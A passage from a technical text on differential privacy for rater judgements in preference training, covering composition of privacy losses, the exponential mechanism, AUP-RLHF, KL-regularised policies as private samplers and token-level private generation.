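With three raters, the exponential mechanism does almost as well as randomised response, and permute-and-flip does better than both. With five raters who all agree, both pooled methods do better than randomised response. If the five split 3 to 2, the majority's choice wins 62 percent of the time under the exponential mechanism, 70 percent under permute-and-flip and 60 percent under randomised response.

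## Protecting all the judgements one rater gives

The privacy guarantees discussed so far mostly cover a single vote, but raters usually cast many. OpenAI's participants ranked responses to as many as twenty prompts. If a developer protects each vote with ε = 1, the protection for all of a rater's votes together is much weaker.

### One vote, one rater or one group

Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two levels of protection. Edge differential privacy hides a single comparison, while individual differential privacy, or rater-level privacy, hides every comparison that one person made. One of their examples is a survey in which 98 students compared extreme statements about immigrants. Several of a student's answers together could reveal their views on immigration, even if a single answer would reveal little.

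A third unit is a group of raters who think alike. If a method protects each rater with ε and δ = 0, it protects any g raters together with gε, because each changed vote multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Researchers call this rule group privacy.

Suppose ten of the 100 raters in the basic-income panel belong to the same church and always vote together. The other 90 votes split 35 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. An observer knows this and thinks the ten are equally likely to have voted for A or B. If the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.5 selects A, the observer's belief that the ten voted for A rises from 50 to 92 percent. The same belief about a single rater, with the other votes tied between A and B, would rise only to about 56 percent.

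The developer cannot offer strong protection to large groups of raters, because their votes are what it wants to learn. If the result hardly depended on how 50 of the 100 raters voted, the developer would learn almost nothing from it about the panel's preference. But the developer can protect one rater who cast 50 votes and still learn from everyone else.

### How the guarantee weakens

Suppose a rater takes the left-wing side on all twenty prompts, and the rater's device applies randomised response at ε = 1 to each vote. Each report matches the true vote 73 percent of the time, but an observer who sees all twenty and guesses the more common side will be right 98.5 percent of the time.

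Under basic composition, m votes at ε each give the rater a total of mε, so this rater's total is 20. In the World Values Survey experiment, a respondent who answered all 94 questions at ε = 1 each would have a total of 94. That total permits a probability ratio of about 10^41, so it gives the respondent no protection.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the total grows in this way for randomised response and the exponential mechanism, and leave respondent-level protection to future work. They argue that the practical difference is limited because the records don't identify respondents. But an observer who knows that someone took part and what some of their answers were may be able to learn more about them without a name.

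### Advanced composition

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that basic composition cannot be improved if δ must be 0. But the worst case that basic composition guards against can be very rare. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is under the true votes than under some alternative set of votes. Losses from independent releases add up.

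In the twenty-vote example, suppose the alternative is that the rater held the opposite view on every prompt. Each vote the device keeps adds 1 to the loss, and each vote it flips subtracts 1. The total loss averages 9.2 and reaches 20 only if the device keeps all twenty votes, which happens about once in 500 runs.

Advanced composition uses δ to set aside the rarest outcomes. If the releases have parameters ε1, ε2 and so on, then for any δ above 0 their combination satisfies differential privacy with

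ε_total = ½ Σ εj² + √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σ εj²).

For m releases with the same ε, the total is mε²/2 + ε√(2m ln(1/δ)). When ε is small, the second term dominates and the total grows with the square root of m instead of with m.

The formula improves on simple addition only when there are many releases and each has a small ε. The table shows how many releases are needed when δ is one in a million.

| ε per vote | Votes needed before advanced composition helps |
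|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 or more | never |

It therefore doesn't help a rater who judges twenty prompts. At ε = 1, the worst case happens once in 500 runs, far too often for a δ of one in a million to cover. It doesn't help the survey respondent at ε = 1 per answer either, because the formula gives a total of 98 for 94 answers, slightly more than simple addition. But at ε = 0.1 per answer, it reduces the total from 9.4 to 5.6.

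### The exponential mechanism's smaller losses

A developer who uses the exponential mechanism can do better than this general formula. When one rater in the 45/35/20 panel moved from A to B at ε = 0.5, A's chance of winning fell by a factor of 1.05 and B's rose by a factor of 1.57. The product of these factors is 1.65, or e^0.5. For any pair of neighbouring data sets, the privacy losses of all the options lie within a range of width ε. Differential privacy alone would allow a range twice as wide, from −ε to ε, and randomised response between two options reaches both ends of it.

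Rogers and Steinke (2021) explain the benefit of this narrower range in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*. They use concentrated differential privacy, which measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ. A method satisfies it if its privacy loss Z obeys

average of exp(tZ) ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ) for every t > 0.

The values of ρ add up over releases, and a total of ρ guarantees (ε′, δ)-differential privacy with ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Any ε-differentially private method has a ρ of at most ε²/2, which leads to the advanced composition formula. For the exponential mechanism, ρ is at most ε²/8.

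Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculated the smallest valid ρ for several methods. With their values, 94 releases at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million give a total ε of about 92 for randomised response between two options, 68 for randomised response among four, and 37 for the exponential mechanism. Even 37 is far too high to protect anyone, but the difference between the methods matters at smaller values of ε.

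*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* finds that a developer who chooses all the questions in advance can run about four times as many exponential mechanisms as general private methods for the same total privacy loss. If each question can depend on earlier results, the best possible guarantee is weaker, so it is better to fix the list of prompts before the first draw.

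### A budget for 50 judgements

Suppose each rater judges 50 prompts with two responses each, and the developer wants a total ε of 8 per rater. Under basic composition, each judgement gets ε = 0.16. If raters randomise their own votes, each rater's device reports the true vote only 54 percent of the time. If the developer pools the true votes, the result depends on how far the more popular response leads. The table compares ways of choosing the more popular response, using a δ of one in a million where one is required.

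| Method | Composition rule | ε per prompt | Leader by 10 votes wins | Leader by 30 votes wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | basic | 0.16 | 69% | 92% |
| Permute-and-flip | basic | 0.16 | 78% | 95% |
| Permute-and-flip | advanced | 0.19 | 81% | 97% |
| Exponential mechanism | its own ρ | 0.38 | 87% | 99.7% |

Permute-and-flip is the better method for a single prompt, but the exponential mechanism is better over 50 prompts because it has a smaller ρ. Rogers and Steinke note that permute-and-flip does not share this advantage. The developer can therefore give each exponential-mechanism draw twice as much ε, which more than makes up for its lower accuracy at equal ε.

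Leads of 10 or 30 votes require far more raters than many preference data sets have. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set of human judgements about whether AI agents leak sensitive information, two to six people judged each training prompt, with a median of two. If a total of ε = 8 is spread over 50 judgements, or 0.16 each, the exponential mechanism would pick the unanimous choice of two raters 54 percent of the time and that of six raters 62 percent, so labels from panels this small would be close to random.

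### More raters or more prompts?

A developer with a fixed total ε can use it to collect a few accurate labels or many unreliable ones. A rough rule for two-way choices lets us compare these options. When a model learns an average preference, a label that matches the panel's majority with probability q is about as useful as (2q − 1)² labels that always match it.

The next table assumes that every rater judges every prompt, that each prompt splits the panel 60 to 40, and that each rater's total ε is 8. The last two columns use the exponential mechanism's own ρ with a δ of one in a million.

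| Raters | Prompts | Majority wins, basic composition | Worth in exact labels | Majority wins, own ρ | Worth in exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 96% | 21 | 99.5% | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 83% | 22 | 98% | 46 |
| 100 | 100 | 69% | 14 | 94% | 76 |
| 200 | 50 | 96% | 42 | over 99.9% | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 83% | 44 | 99.5% | 98 |

Under basic composition, having 100 raters judge more than about 50 prompts makes the whole set of labels less useful, while recruiting another 100 raters roughly doubles the set's value. Under the more precise calculation, adding prompts is still worthwhile when there are already 100, and doubling the prompts from 50 to 100 helps the developer more than doubling the raters.

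The two calculations also lead to different conclusions about how many judgements to ask of each rater. Suppose 1,000 raters share 500 prompts. If each rater judges ten prompts, every prompt has 20 raters, and ε is 0.8 under basic composition. If each judges 50, every prompt has 100 raters, and ε is 0.16. With a 60/40 split, the majority wins 83 percent of the time in both cases, because the larger lead exactly offsets the smaller ε. Using the exponential mechanism's own ρ, the majority wins 85 percent of the time with ten judgements each and 98 percent with 50.

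Collecting more judgements per prompt also helps regardless of privacy, because a panel of 100 is less likely than a panel of 20 to have an unrepresentative majority. When people's values differ on a prompt, the split is often closer than 60/40, and the developer then needs more raters or fewer prompts than the table shows.

### Why randomised response gets worse

The budget above assumes the developer wants a separate label for each prompt. A developer who wants only a reward model doesn't need to protect every label separately. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with n raters who each make m comparisons. It treats the prompts and responses as public and protects all of a rater's choices together.

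They first analysed randomised response with ε/m for each comparison, so that the rater's total is ε. The reward model is a weighted sum of d features of a response, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. Their upper bound on the error is proportional to

(e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) × d/√(nm).

As raters provide more data, the second factor shrinks, but the first grows because each comparison gets more noise. For large m, the first factor is close to 2m/ε and the bound grows in proportion to d√m/(ε√n), so the estimate gets worse when every rater contributes more.

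This happens only after a certain point. The table shows the values of their formula at ε = 8 for a fixed number of raters, scaled so that the error is 1 when each rater makes one comparison.

| Comparisons per rater | Choices kept | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 54% | 1.77 |

A developer with 50 comparisons from each rater could therefore reduce the bound by 63 percent by discarding 46 of them and applying randomised response at ε = 2 to the other four. This improvement is simple, but it wastes most of the raters' work.

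Zhang and colleagues also proved that the error of any method with rater-level privacy must, in the worst case, be at least of order

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m × nε).

The first term comes from sampling error and the second from privacy. Both shrink as m grows, so this lower bound does not rule out a method that benefits from more comparisons.

### AUP-RLHF

Their own method, AUP-RLHF, leaves the choices unchanged and adds noise during the training of the reward model. It builds on DP-SGD, the method that adds noise to clipped gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes to the model's weights that would make it fit some data better. Each training step works as follows:

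1. Draw a random batch of raters and average each rater's gradients over that rater's comparisons.
2. Check, with added noise, whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of one another. If they do not, stop training.
3. For each rater, count how many raters in the batch have averages within 2τ. Drop the rater if the count is below half the batch and keep the rater if it is at least two thirds. In between, keep the rater with a probability that rises with the count.
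4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and update the model.

In ordinary DP-SGD at the rater level, the developer clips each rater's average gradient to a fixed length C and adds noise in proportion to C. The amount of noise is the same whether each rater made 50 comparisons or one. AUP-RLHF uses the fact that averages vary less over more data, so τ can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons per rater.

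With this method, the part of the error due to privacy is at most of order d√d/(√m × nε), up to logarithmic factors. This upper bound shrinks as each rater gives more judgements, but it is larger than the lower bound by a factor of d, which is a large gap for a model with hundreds of features.

The accuracy result also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features and that the comparisons cover every direction in which responses can differ. It further assumes that all raters share the same underlying reward function, so that their disagreements are random. If raters hold opposing values, their average gradients may stay far apart however many comparisons they make. The developer would then have to increase τ, which also increases the noise, or accept that the method drops some raters or stops. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but the method would lose its advantage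 over DP-SGD.

### Results on film reviews and summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on writing positive film reviews, with ten judgements from each of 2,500 users, and on summarising Reddit posts, with 50 from each of 1,800 users. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B at ε = 3 and ε = 8, with δ = 1/100,000. They updated only the last layer of the reward model, which fits the assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features.

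They compared the method with three others that protect everything from one user:

- Randomised response used ε/m for each comparison.
- Rater-level DP-SGD clipped each user's average gradient to a fixed length.
- The group-privacy method used a guarantee for single comparisons strict enough to cover all of one user's comparisons together.

AUP-RLHF did best on both tasks. For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with the same model's output before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won fewer than half of these comparisons, so preference training had made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma-2-2B was 39 percent at ε = 3 and 63 percent at ε = 8.

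The method therefore produced a useful model only where its formal guarantee was weak, since ε = 8 allows a probability ratio of almost 3,000. The randomised-response baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. With 50 comparisons per user at ε = 8, it left only 54 percent of the choices unchanged. By the paper's formula, it would have done much better with four.

The amount of noise in each method shows where the gain came from. These figures are for the summarisation data.

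| ε | Comparisons per user | Noise in AUP-RLHF | Noise in rater-level DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.366 | 1.101 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.429 | 2.402 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.139 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.461 | 1.182 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.086 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.189 | 0.750 |

AUP-RLHF adds slightly more noise at ε = 1 with 50 comparisons per user, although Zhang and colleagues write that it always adds less. Its noise also grows with the number of comparisons per user, although in theory more comparisons should help. They explain that the total number of comparisons was fixed, so more per user meant fewer users in each batch. For a developer who can pay for 90,000 judgements, this favours recruiting 18,000 people for five each over recruiting 1,800 for 50 each.

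### Later work

Cai and colleagues protect all of a person's comparisons when ranking a fixed set of items, such as competing AI models. One method fits Bradley–Terry scores once, after adding a random term and a penalty on large scores to the function it minimises. The other counts how often each item wins and adds noise to the counts. A person who made m comparisons can change the counts by at most 2m in total, so Laplace noise with scale 2m/ε is enough. They prove that no method with the same guarantee can make the error shrink at a faster rate. But these methods score only the listed items, whereas a reward model also has to score new responses.

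Most recent work on private preference training still protects units smaller than all of one rater's judgements. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) randomises each label separately, and *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects one record (a prompt, its responses and the preference between them). In *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, Xia and Gu (2026) rank language models using Cai and colleagues' method of fitting scores, and add confidence intervals for each model's score and rank. Their guarantee covers a single comparison, so by group privacy, a person who contributed 50 comparisons at ε = 1 would have a guarantee of only ε = 50 for all of them together.

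## When the trained model is itself an exponential mechanism

The private methods in the earlier sections all add randomness to the votes, to the choice of a winner or to the training. A language model already chooses its responses at random, and training with a KL penalty gives those responses probabilities of the same form as the exponential mechanism's. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, conclude that a response sampled from such a model is differentially private without added noise. (This is not the group that developed AUP-RLHF.) The mathematics is short and correct, but the guarantee depends on conditions that deployed chatbots rarely meet.

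### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the penalty η × KL(π ‖ π0). As in the derivation of DPO, the exact solution is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/η) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/η).

The sum runs over all possible responses. To see why this is the best policy, solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = η log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + η log Z. Putting this into the objective makes π0 cancel and leaves

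η log Z − η KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

The exponential mechanism gives each option a weight of exp(ε × s/2Δ). The two formulas match term by term.

| Exponential mechanism | Training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Option | Response |
| Score s | Reward r |
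| ε/2Δ | 1/η |
| Base measure μ | Reference model π0 |
| One random draw | One sampled response |

The base measure comes from McSherry and Talwar's original version of the mechanism. The simpler formula that omits the base measure corresponds to a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

Setting 1/η equal to ε/(2Δ) gives ε = 2Δ/η. A developer who uses the exponential mechanism chooses ε and accepts the resulting randomness. In preference training, the developer usually chooses η to keep the model's text sensible, which determines ε.

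### Why one response is private

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any reference model, one response sampled from π* is differentially private with ε = 2Δ/η and δ = 0, where Δ is the sensitivity of the reward.

The proof follows the one for the exponential mechanism. Changing one person's data changes exp(r(a)/η) by a factor of at most e^(Δ/η), and π0(a) stays the same. The weight of each response and the sum Z therefore change by at most that factor, so the probability of the response, which is their ratio, changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/η).

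The reference model can favour some responses over others as strongly as the developer likes, but it must not depend on the votes that need protection. Some developers train in rounds and use each round's model as the reference for the next. If they use the same rewards in two rounds, the final policy is proportional to π0(a) exp(2r(a)/η), which doubles ε.

### An example with 1,000 raters

Suppose 1,000 raters give each candidate response a rating between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average. One rater can change an average by at most 0.001. With η = 0.1,

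ε = 2 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.02.

Suppose an observer thinks a rater is equally likely to have given either of two ratings. After seeing one response, the observer could be at most 50.5 percent sure which rating it was. As a group, the raters still have a large influence. If one response has an average rating of 0.9 and another has 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^4, or about 55.

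A smaller η makes the model follow the ratings more closely but weakens the privacy guarantee. Adding raters strengthens the guarantee without reducing the effect of the average.

| η | Effect of a 0.4 lead on the odds | ε with 100 raters | ε with 1,000 raters | ε with 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | × 55 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | × 2.4 × 10^17 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

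This example assumes that all 1,000 raters judge every response. Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that allows the number of ratings averaged to differ between responses. It covers adding or removing a rating, and its ε depends on the response with the fewest ratings. With η = 0.1, ε is 0.04 if every response has 1,000 ratings, but 4 if one response has only 11.

### How the reference model replaces ln k

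The accuracy bound for the exponential mechanism grows with ln k, where k is the number of options. For a language model, the options are all the texts it could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 32,000^300 possible texts of 300 tokens, so ln k is about 3,112. At η = 0.01, the ordinary bound would allow a shortfall in reward of about 31, which is uninformative because rewards range from 0 to 1 and the shortfall can never exceed 1.

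The reference model solves this problem because it gives almost all of those texts, most of them gibberish, a negligible probability. Let q be the probability that the reference model produces a response with a reward of at least g. Z is then at least q × exp(g/η). All the responses with rewards of g − t or less have a total weight of at most exp((g − t)/η), because their reference probabilities add up to no more than 1. Dividing one by the other gives

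Pr[reward ≤ g − t] ≤ exp(−t/η)/q.

So with probability at least 1 − p, the reward is at least

g − η × ln(1/(pq)).

This bound has 1/q where the earlier one had k, the number of options. McSherry and Talwar's original bound has the same form, with the base measure of the good options in place of q.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses has a reward of 0.9 or more. At η = 0.01, the trained model's response has a reward of at least 0.80 with 95 percent probability. If only one in a million has a reward that high, the 0.80 falls to 0.73. With 1,000 raters, ε is 0.2 for a single response from the trained model.

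However, the reference model's probabilities can also work against the raters' preferences. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to argue for basic income as to set out both sides. At η = 0.1, the balanced response needs an average rating 0.30 higher for the trained model to be equally likely to give either response. Raising its average that much would take 300 of the 1,000 raters changing their rating of it from 0 to 1. McSherry and Talwar's bound concerns whether the chosen response scores highly, so a model that mostly repeats the reference model's most likely answer can satisfy it if that answer also scores well.

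### A reward model fitted to comparisons

No panel can rate every text a model might write, so the developer fits a reward model. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple one that describes each response by d known numbers, called features, and computes the reward as their weighted sum. They assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, where length is the square root of the sum of squares, so all rewards lie between −B and B. The developer chooses the weights that make n observed comparisons most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

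The theorem also requires the comparisons to cover every direction in which responses can differ. Each comparison gives a difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Along any direction, the squared components of these differences must add up to at least n/(cd), where c is a constant. If all the differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over the d features, c is 1.

Under these assumptions, one sampled response satisfies label privacy for a single comparison with

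ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) × cd/(nη).

The guarantee gets stronger in proportion to the number of comparisons but weakens exponentially as the permitted rewards grow. Both effects depend on how far the fitted weights move when one rater reverses a comparison. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the best fit, and the reversal changes it by the difference between the two responses' features. The weights then move until the slope is zero again, and they move further where the log-likelihood is flatter.

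Each comparison adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first response. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent. If B = 1, the reward gap can be as large as 2, and p(1 − p) can fall to 0.105. If B = 5, the gap can be as large as 10, and p(1 − p) can fall to 0.000045. Comparisons this predictable constrain the weights only weakly, so one reversed vote could change them a lot.

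The theorem's factor of 2 + 2e^(2B) is 16.8 for B = 1 and 44,055 for B = 5. Both figures appear to be too small. The proof in the paper's appendix uses Δ/η where the paper's own lemma gives 2Δ/η. It also takes the difference between two lists of features to have a length of at most 1, but two lists of length 1 can be 2 apart. Following the steps above with these two corrections gives a factor of

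4 × (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)),

which is 38.1 for B = 1 and 88,114 for B = 5. The table shows the result for 100 features, 100,000 evenly spread comparisons and η = 0.1.

| B | Highest agreement the model can predict | ε as published | ε as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 441 | 881 |

With B = 1, the guarantee is useful, but the reward model cannot represent a comparison on which 95 percent of raters agree. Raising B to 5 lets the model represent near-unanimity but makes the guarantee meaningless. To bring the corrected ε down to 1, the developer would need about 38,000 comparisons for B = 1 and 88 million for B = 5.

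The number of comparisons needed also grows with the number of features. The last layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 features, so even with B = 1 and perfectly even coverage, the developer would need about 1.6 million comparisons for ε = 1. This guarantee protects only a single comparison, not everything that one rater contributed.

These are worst-case figures. In most data sets, few comparisons have a reward gap near 10, so reversing one vote probably moves the weights much less than the theorem's bound. But the developer cannot promise raters the smaller figure without proving it for every possible set of votes.

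### Bounded rewards and even coverage

Maximum likelihood does not bound rewards by itself. If every rater prefers the response that contains some feature, raising that feature's weight makes the observed votes more probable, so the fitted weight grows without bound. The developer therefore has to choose the limit B before looking at the votes and enforce it during fitting.

Covering every feature evenly is harder. Suppose one feature marks responses about a rare religious practice and differs by 1 in only five of the 100,000 comparisons. The squares of the differences in that direction add up to 5 instead of 1,000. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, ε rises from 0.38 to 76. The five raters largely determine how the model responds to that feature, so the model's response can reveal a lot about any one of them. If a feature never differs, the theorem gives no guarantee.

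A developer can solve both problems by adding a penalty of (w/2) × (length of the weights)² to the function that the fitting procedure minimises. This penalty supplies a curvature of at least w in every direction, so one reversed vote can move the weights by at most 2/w. By the lemma,

ε = 4/(wη),

whatever the coverage and however large the rewards. With w = 100 and η = 0.1, this is 0.4. The cost is that the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. In the example with 100 features, it would shrink a typical weight by a little under 30 percent if the raters were fairly evenly divided. It would shrink the weight of the rare religious feature by about 99 percent, so the model would hardly learn from those five votes.

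Zhang and colleagues also offer a version of their theorem with a smaller ε and a positive δ. It subtracts a penalty from the rewards of responses that resemble little in the data, which makes them unlikely to appear. The penalty depends only on the prompts and responses, so reversing a vote does not change it. But their formula for δ includes the number of possible responses as a factor. For 300-token texts and η = 0.1, a δ of 1 in 100,000 would require the penalties for responses that resemble much of the data and those that resemble little of it to differ by about 312, while the rewards differ by at most 2 when B = 1.

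### Learned features and imperfect training

The assumption of known features fits a reward model in which the developer trains only the last layer, as in the AUP-RLHF experiments. If the developer trains the whole network, the features depend on the votes, and changing one vote could in principle lead to a quite different solution. The lemma still holds, but applying it requires a value for Δ. Clipping the rewards to the range from −1 to 1 guarantees only that Δ is at most 2, which gives ε = 40 at η = 0.1.

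DPO has the same difficulty. It aims at the same best policy, but its reward is only implicit in the weights of the whole language model, so the theorem for weighted sums of known features does not apply.

The proof also assumes that training reaches π* exactly. Nobody can compute Z for all possible texts, so developers approach π* by adjusting the model in small steps. Zhang and colleagues reply that a good approximation is enough. If the probability of every response is within a factor of e^h of its exact value on both neighbouring data sets, ε rises by at most 2h.

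This reply is correct, but the condition is hard to meet for long texts. Suppose training gets the probability of each token right to within 1 percent. Over 300 tokens, the errors can multiply to a factor of 1.01^300, or about 20, which makes h about 3. The guarantee for one response then weakens from ε = 0.02 to about 6. The average KL divergence, which developers usually monitor during training, can be small even when the probabilities of some rare responses are far from their exact values.

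The way a chatbot samples its responses can also break the match. Many systems divide the model's raw scores for the next token (logits) by a number called the temperature. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 doubles ε. At a temperature of zero, the system always gives the most likely answer, which removes the randomness that differential privacy requires.

Another common setting, top-k sampling, allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) points out that the privacy guarantee fails if the list of allowed tokens depends on the confidential data. One person's data may push a token off the list, so its probability drops from a positive value to zero. No finite ε can bound that change, however large η is.

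### The cost of repeated sampling

The guarantee's most serious limit is that it covers only one response. Each response is another draw from the same confidential data, and the privacy losses add up. The table continues the example with ε = 0.02 per response and uses δ = 1/100,000 for the last two columns. The middle column uses the version of advanced composition that Zhang and colleagues cite.

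| Responses | Basic composition | Advanced composition | The exponential mechanism's own ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 98 |

The sharper formula from the previous section gives 3.2 instead of 3.4 for 1,000 responses and 296 instead of 500 for a million.

The last column can use the exponential mechanism's smaller ρ because the reference model cancels from the privacy loss, which keeps the losses within the narrow range that ρ requires. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) recommends composition rules based on this property, called bounded range, for repeated use of the exponential mechanism. Harrison and Manurangsi show that the value used here, ρ = ε²/8 per response, is exact for the worst bounded-range mechanism as ε approaches zero, so calculating ρ more finely would hardly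 help at ε = 0.02. The composition rule also holds when users choose their prompts after reading earlier responses.

A total of 1.6 for 1,000 responses gives reasonable protection. But a popular chatbot can produce a million responses in a short time, which raises the total to 98, and that gives no protection. With the fitted reward model in the earlier example, where the corrected ε is 0.38 for B = 1, the total reaches 47 after only 1,000 responses.

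The privacy loss also depends on how the developer computes the rewards. If each prompt has its own ratings, only responses to that prompt add to the privacy loss of those ratings. If the developer fits one reward model to all the comparisons, every comparison affects every weight, so each answer to a question about cooking adds to the privacy loss of a vote about basic income.

The privacy guarantee does not cover releasing the trained model's weights. Anyone who has them can calculate the exact probability of any response, so the randomness of sampling no longer hides the ratings. In the example with 1,000 raters, if one rater changes the rating of response A from 0 to 1, the odds of A against any other response rise by 1 percent. An observer who knows the other ratings can calculate the odds for each possible value of the remaining one and see which matches the model. A service that reports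 exact token probabilities alongside its responses creates the same problem. If it doesn't report them, an observer can still estimate them from enough samples, which the next section examines.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one for the policy itself, and they describe the choice as a trade-off. Other methods let the developer sample from the finished policy without limit, but they add noise at some stage and so perform worse. Zhang and colleagues describe their privacy as coming "for free" because they leave the training algorithm unchanged.

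The comparison is fair only when few responses are needed. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* analyses the alternative, which is to randomise the labels and then train with the same KL penalty. Its bound on the loss in the penalised objective is proportional to 1/((e^ε − 1)² × n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 therefore takes about 270 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. The developer has to collect them only once, because every later response is post-processing, as is the release of the weights.

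A developer could copy PATE to allow unlimited use while keeping the small privacy loss of the first few responses. In the example with 1,000 raters, the developer would sample 1,000 responses from the trained model, at a total ε of 1.6, and delete that model. Training a fresh copy of the reference model on those responses is post-processing, so the developer could publish its weights. The new model would learn only as much about the raters' preferences as can be learned from 1,000 examples.

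### Sampling one token at a time

The analysis above treats a whole response as one draw. A language model produces a response token by token, giving each possible next token a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Sampling a token is therefore also a form of the exponential mechanism, with the logit as the score. InvisibleInk uses this fact to generate text from confidential documents such as hospital records.

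The method works with a batch of documents, here N of them. For each new token, it takes these steps:

1. Run the model once for each document, with that document in the prompt, and once with no document. The run with no document gives the public logits.
2. Subtract the public logits from each document's logits, and clip each difference to the range from −C to C.
3. Average the clipped differences and add the result to the public logits.
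4. Divide by the temperature τ and sample a token.

The resulting probability is proportional to

exp(public logit/τ) × exp(average clipped difference/τ).

This distribution has the same form as π0(a) exp(r(a)/η), with the public model in place of the reference model, the average clipped difference in place of the reward, and τ in place of η. Replacing one document with an empty one changes the average by at most C/N, so each token has ε = 2C/(Nτ).

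The public logits contain the model's existing knowledge of grammar and ordinary facts, which the method does not have to hide. An earlier method, from *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, clipped the whole logits. Vinod and colleagues found that, for hospital discharge summaries, a limit of about 1 leaves more than 95 percent of the differences between private and public logits unchanged, while clipping the whole logits requires a limit of about 8. The smaller limit gives the same privacy with about an eighth as many documents and model runs.

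They also found a private form of top-k sampling, which keeps every token whose public logit is no more than 2C/N below the kth-highest public logit. This list depends only on public information, and no single document can move a token from outside it into the top k. With k = 100, this adds about ten tokens.

Each token adds to the privacy loss, so the total for a text of T tokens is ρ = TC²/(2N²τ²). With T = 500 tokens, N = 31 documents, C = 1 and τ = 1, this gives ε = 4.1 at a δ of one in a million. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on the length of the response, because the reward applies to the response as a whole.

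In the experiment on discharge summaries, Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial summaries at ε = 10 and measured their resemblance to real ones with MAUVE, a score on which higher is better. With 8 to 16 model runs per token, InvisibleInk scored about 71 to 74 percent. The earlier method needed 64 to 128 runs to reach about 70 to 72 percent. But the same model scored 68.6 percent without seeing any private documents, so the documents added only a few points. At ε = 1, with 31 documents per summary, InvisibleInk scored 69.2 percent, barely higher than without the documents.

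Averaging over many documents is essential. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on a user's own device and rewrites the sensitive parts of a question before sending it to a chatbot. The program also samples tokens from clipped logits, but it has only one text and so nothing to average, which makes the sensitivity the whole clipping range. If it spreads a total ε of 10 over ten tokens, the most suitable token can be at most 1.65 times as likely as the least suitable one. The guarantee covers only the passages the program detects as sensitive.

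Neither method protects raters. If the developer has trained the underlying model on raters' votes, those votes also affect the public logits, which both methods leave unprotected.

A developer could adapt InvisibleInk to raters by dividing them into 31 groups and training a separate model on each group's judgements. These models would take the place of the documents, and the original reference model would supply the public logits. Clipping would limit each group's influence even if its reward model was unbounded, its features were learned or its training stopped early. The guarantee would also cover everything one rater contributed.

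This version would take a lot of compute to run, because every token would need 32 models. It would also use up its privacy budget quickly. InvisibleInk uses each document for only one text, but the same groups of raters would influence every response. At the settings above, the ε for hiding whether the developer used a group's judgements would be 4.1 after the first 500-token response and 64 after a hundred.

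## What repeated answers reveal about the votes

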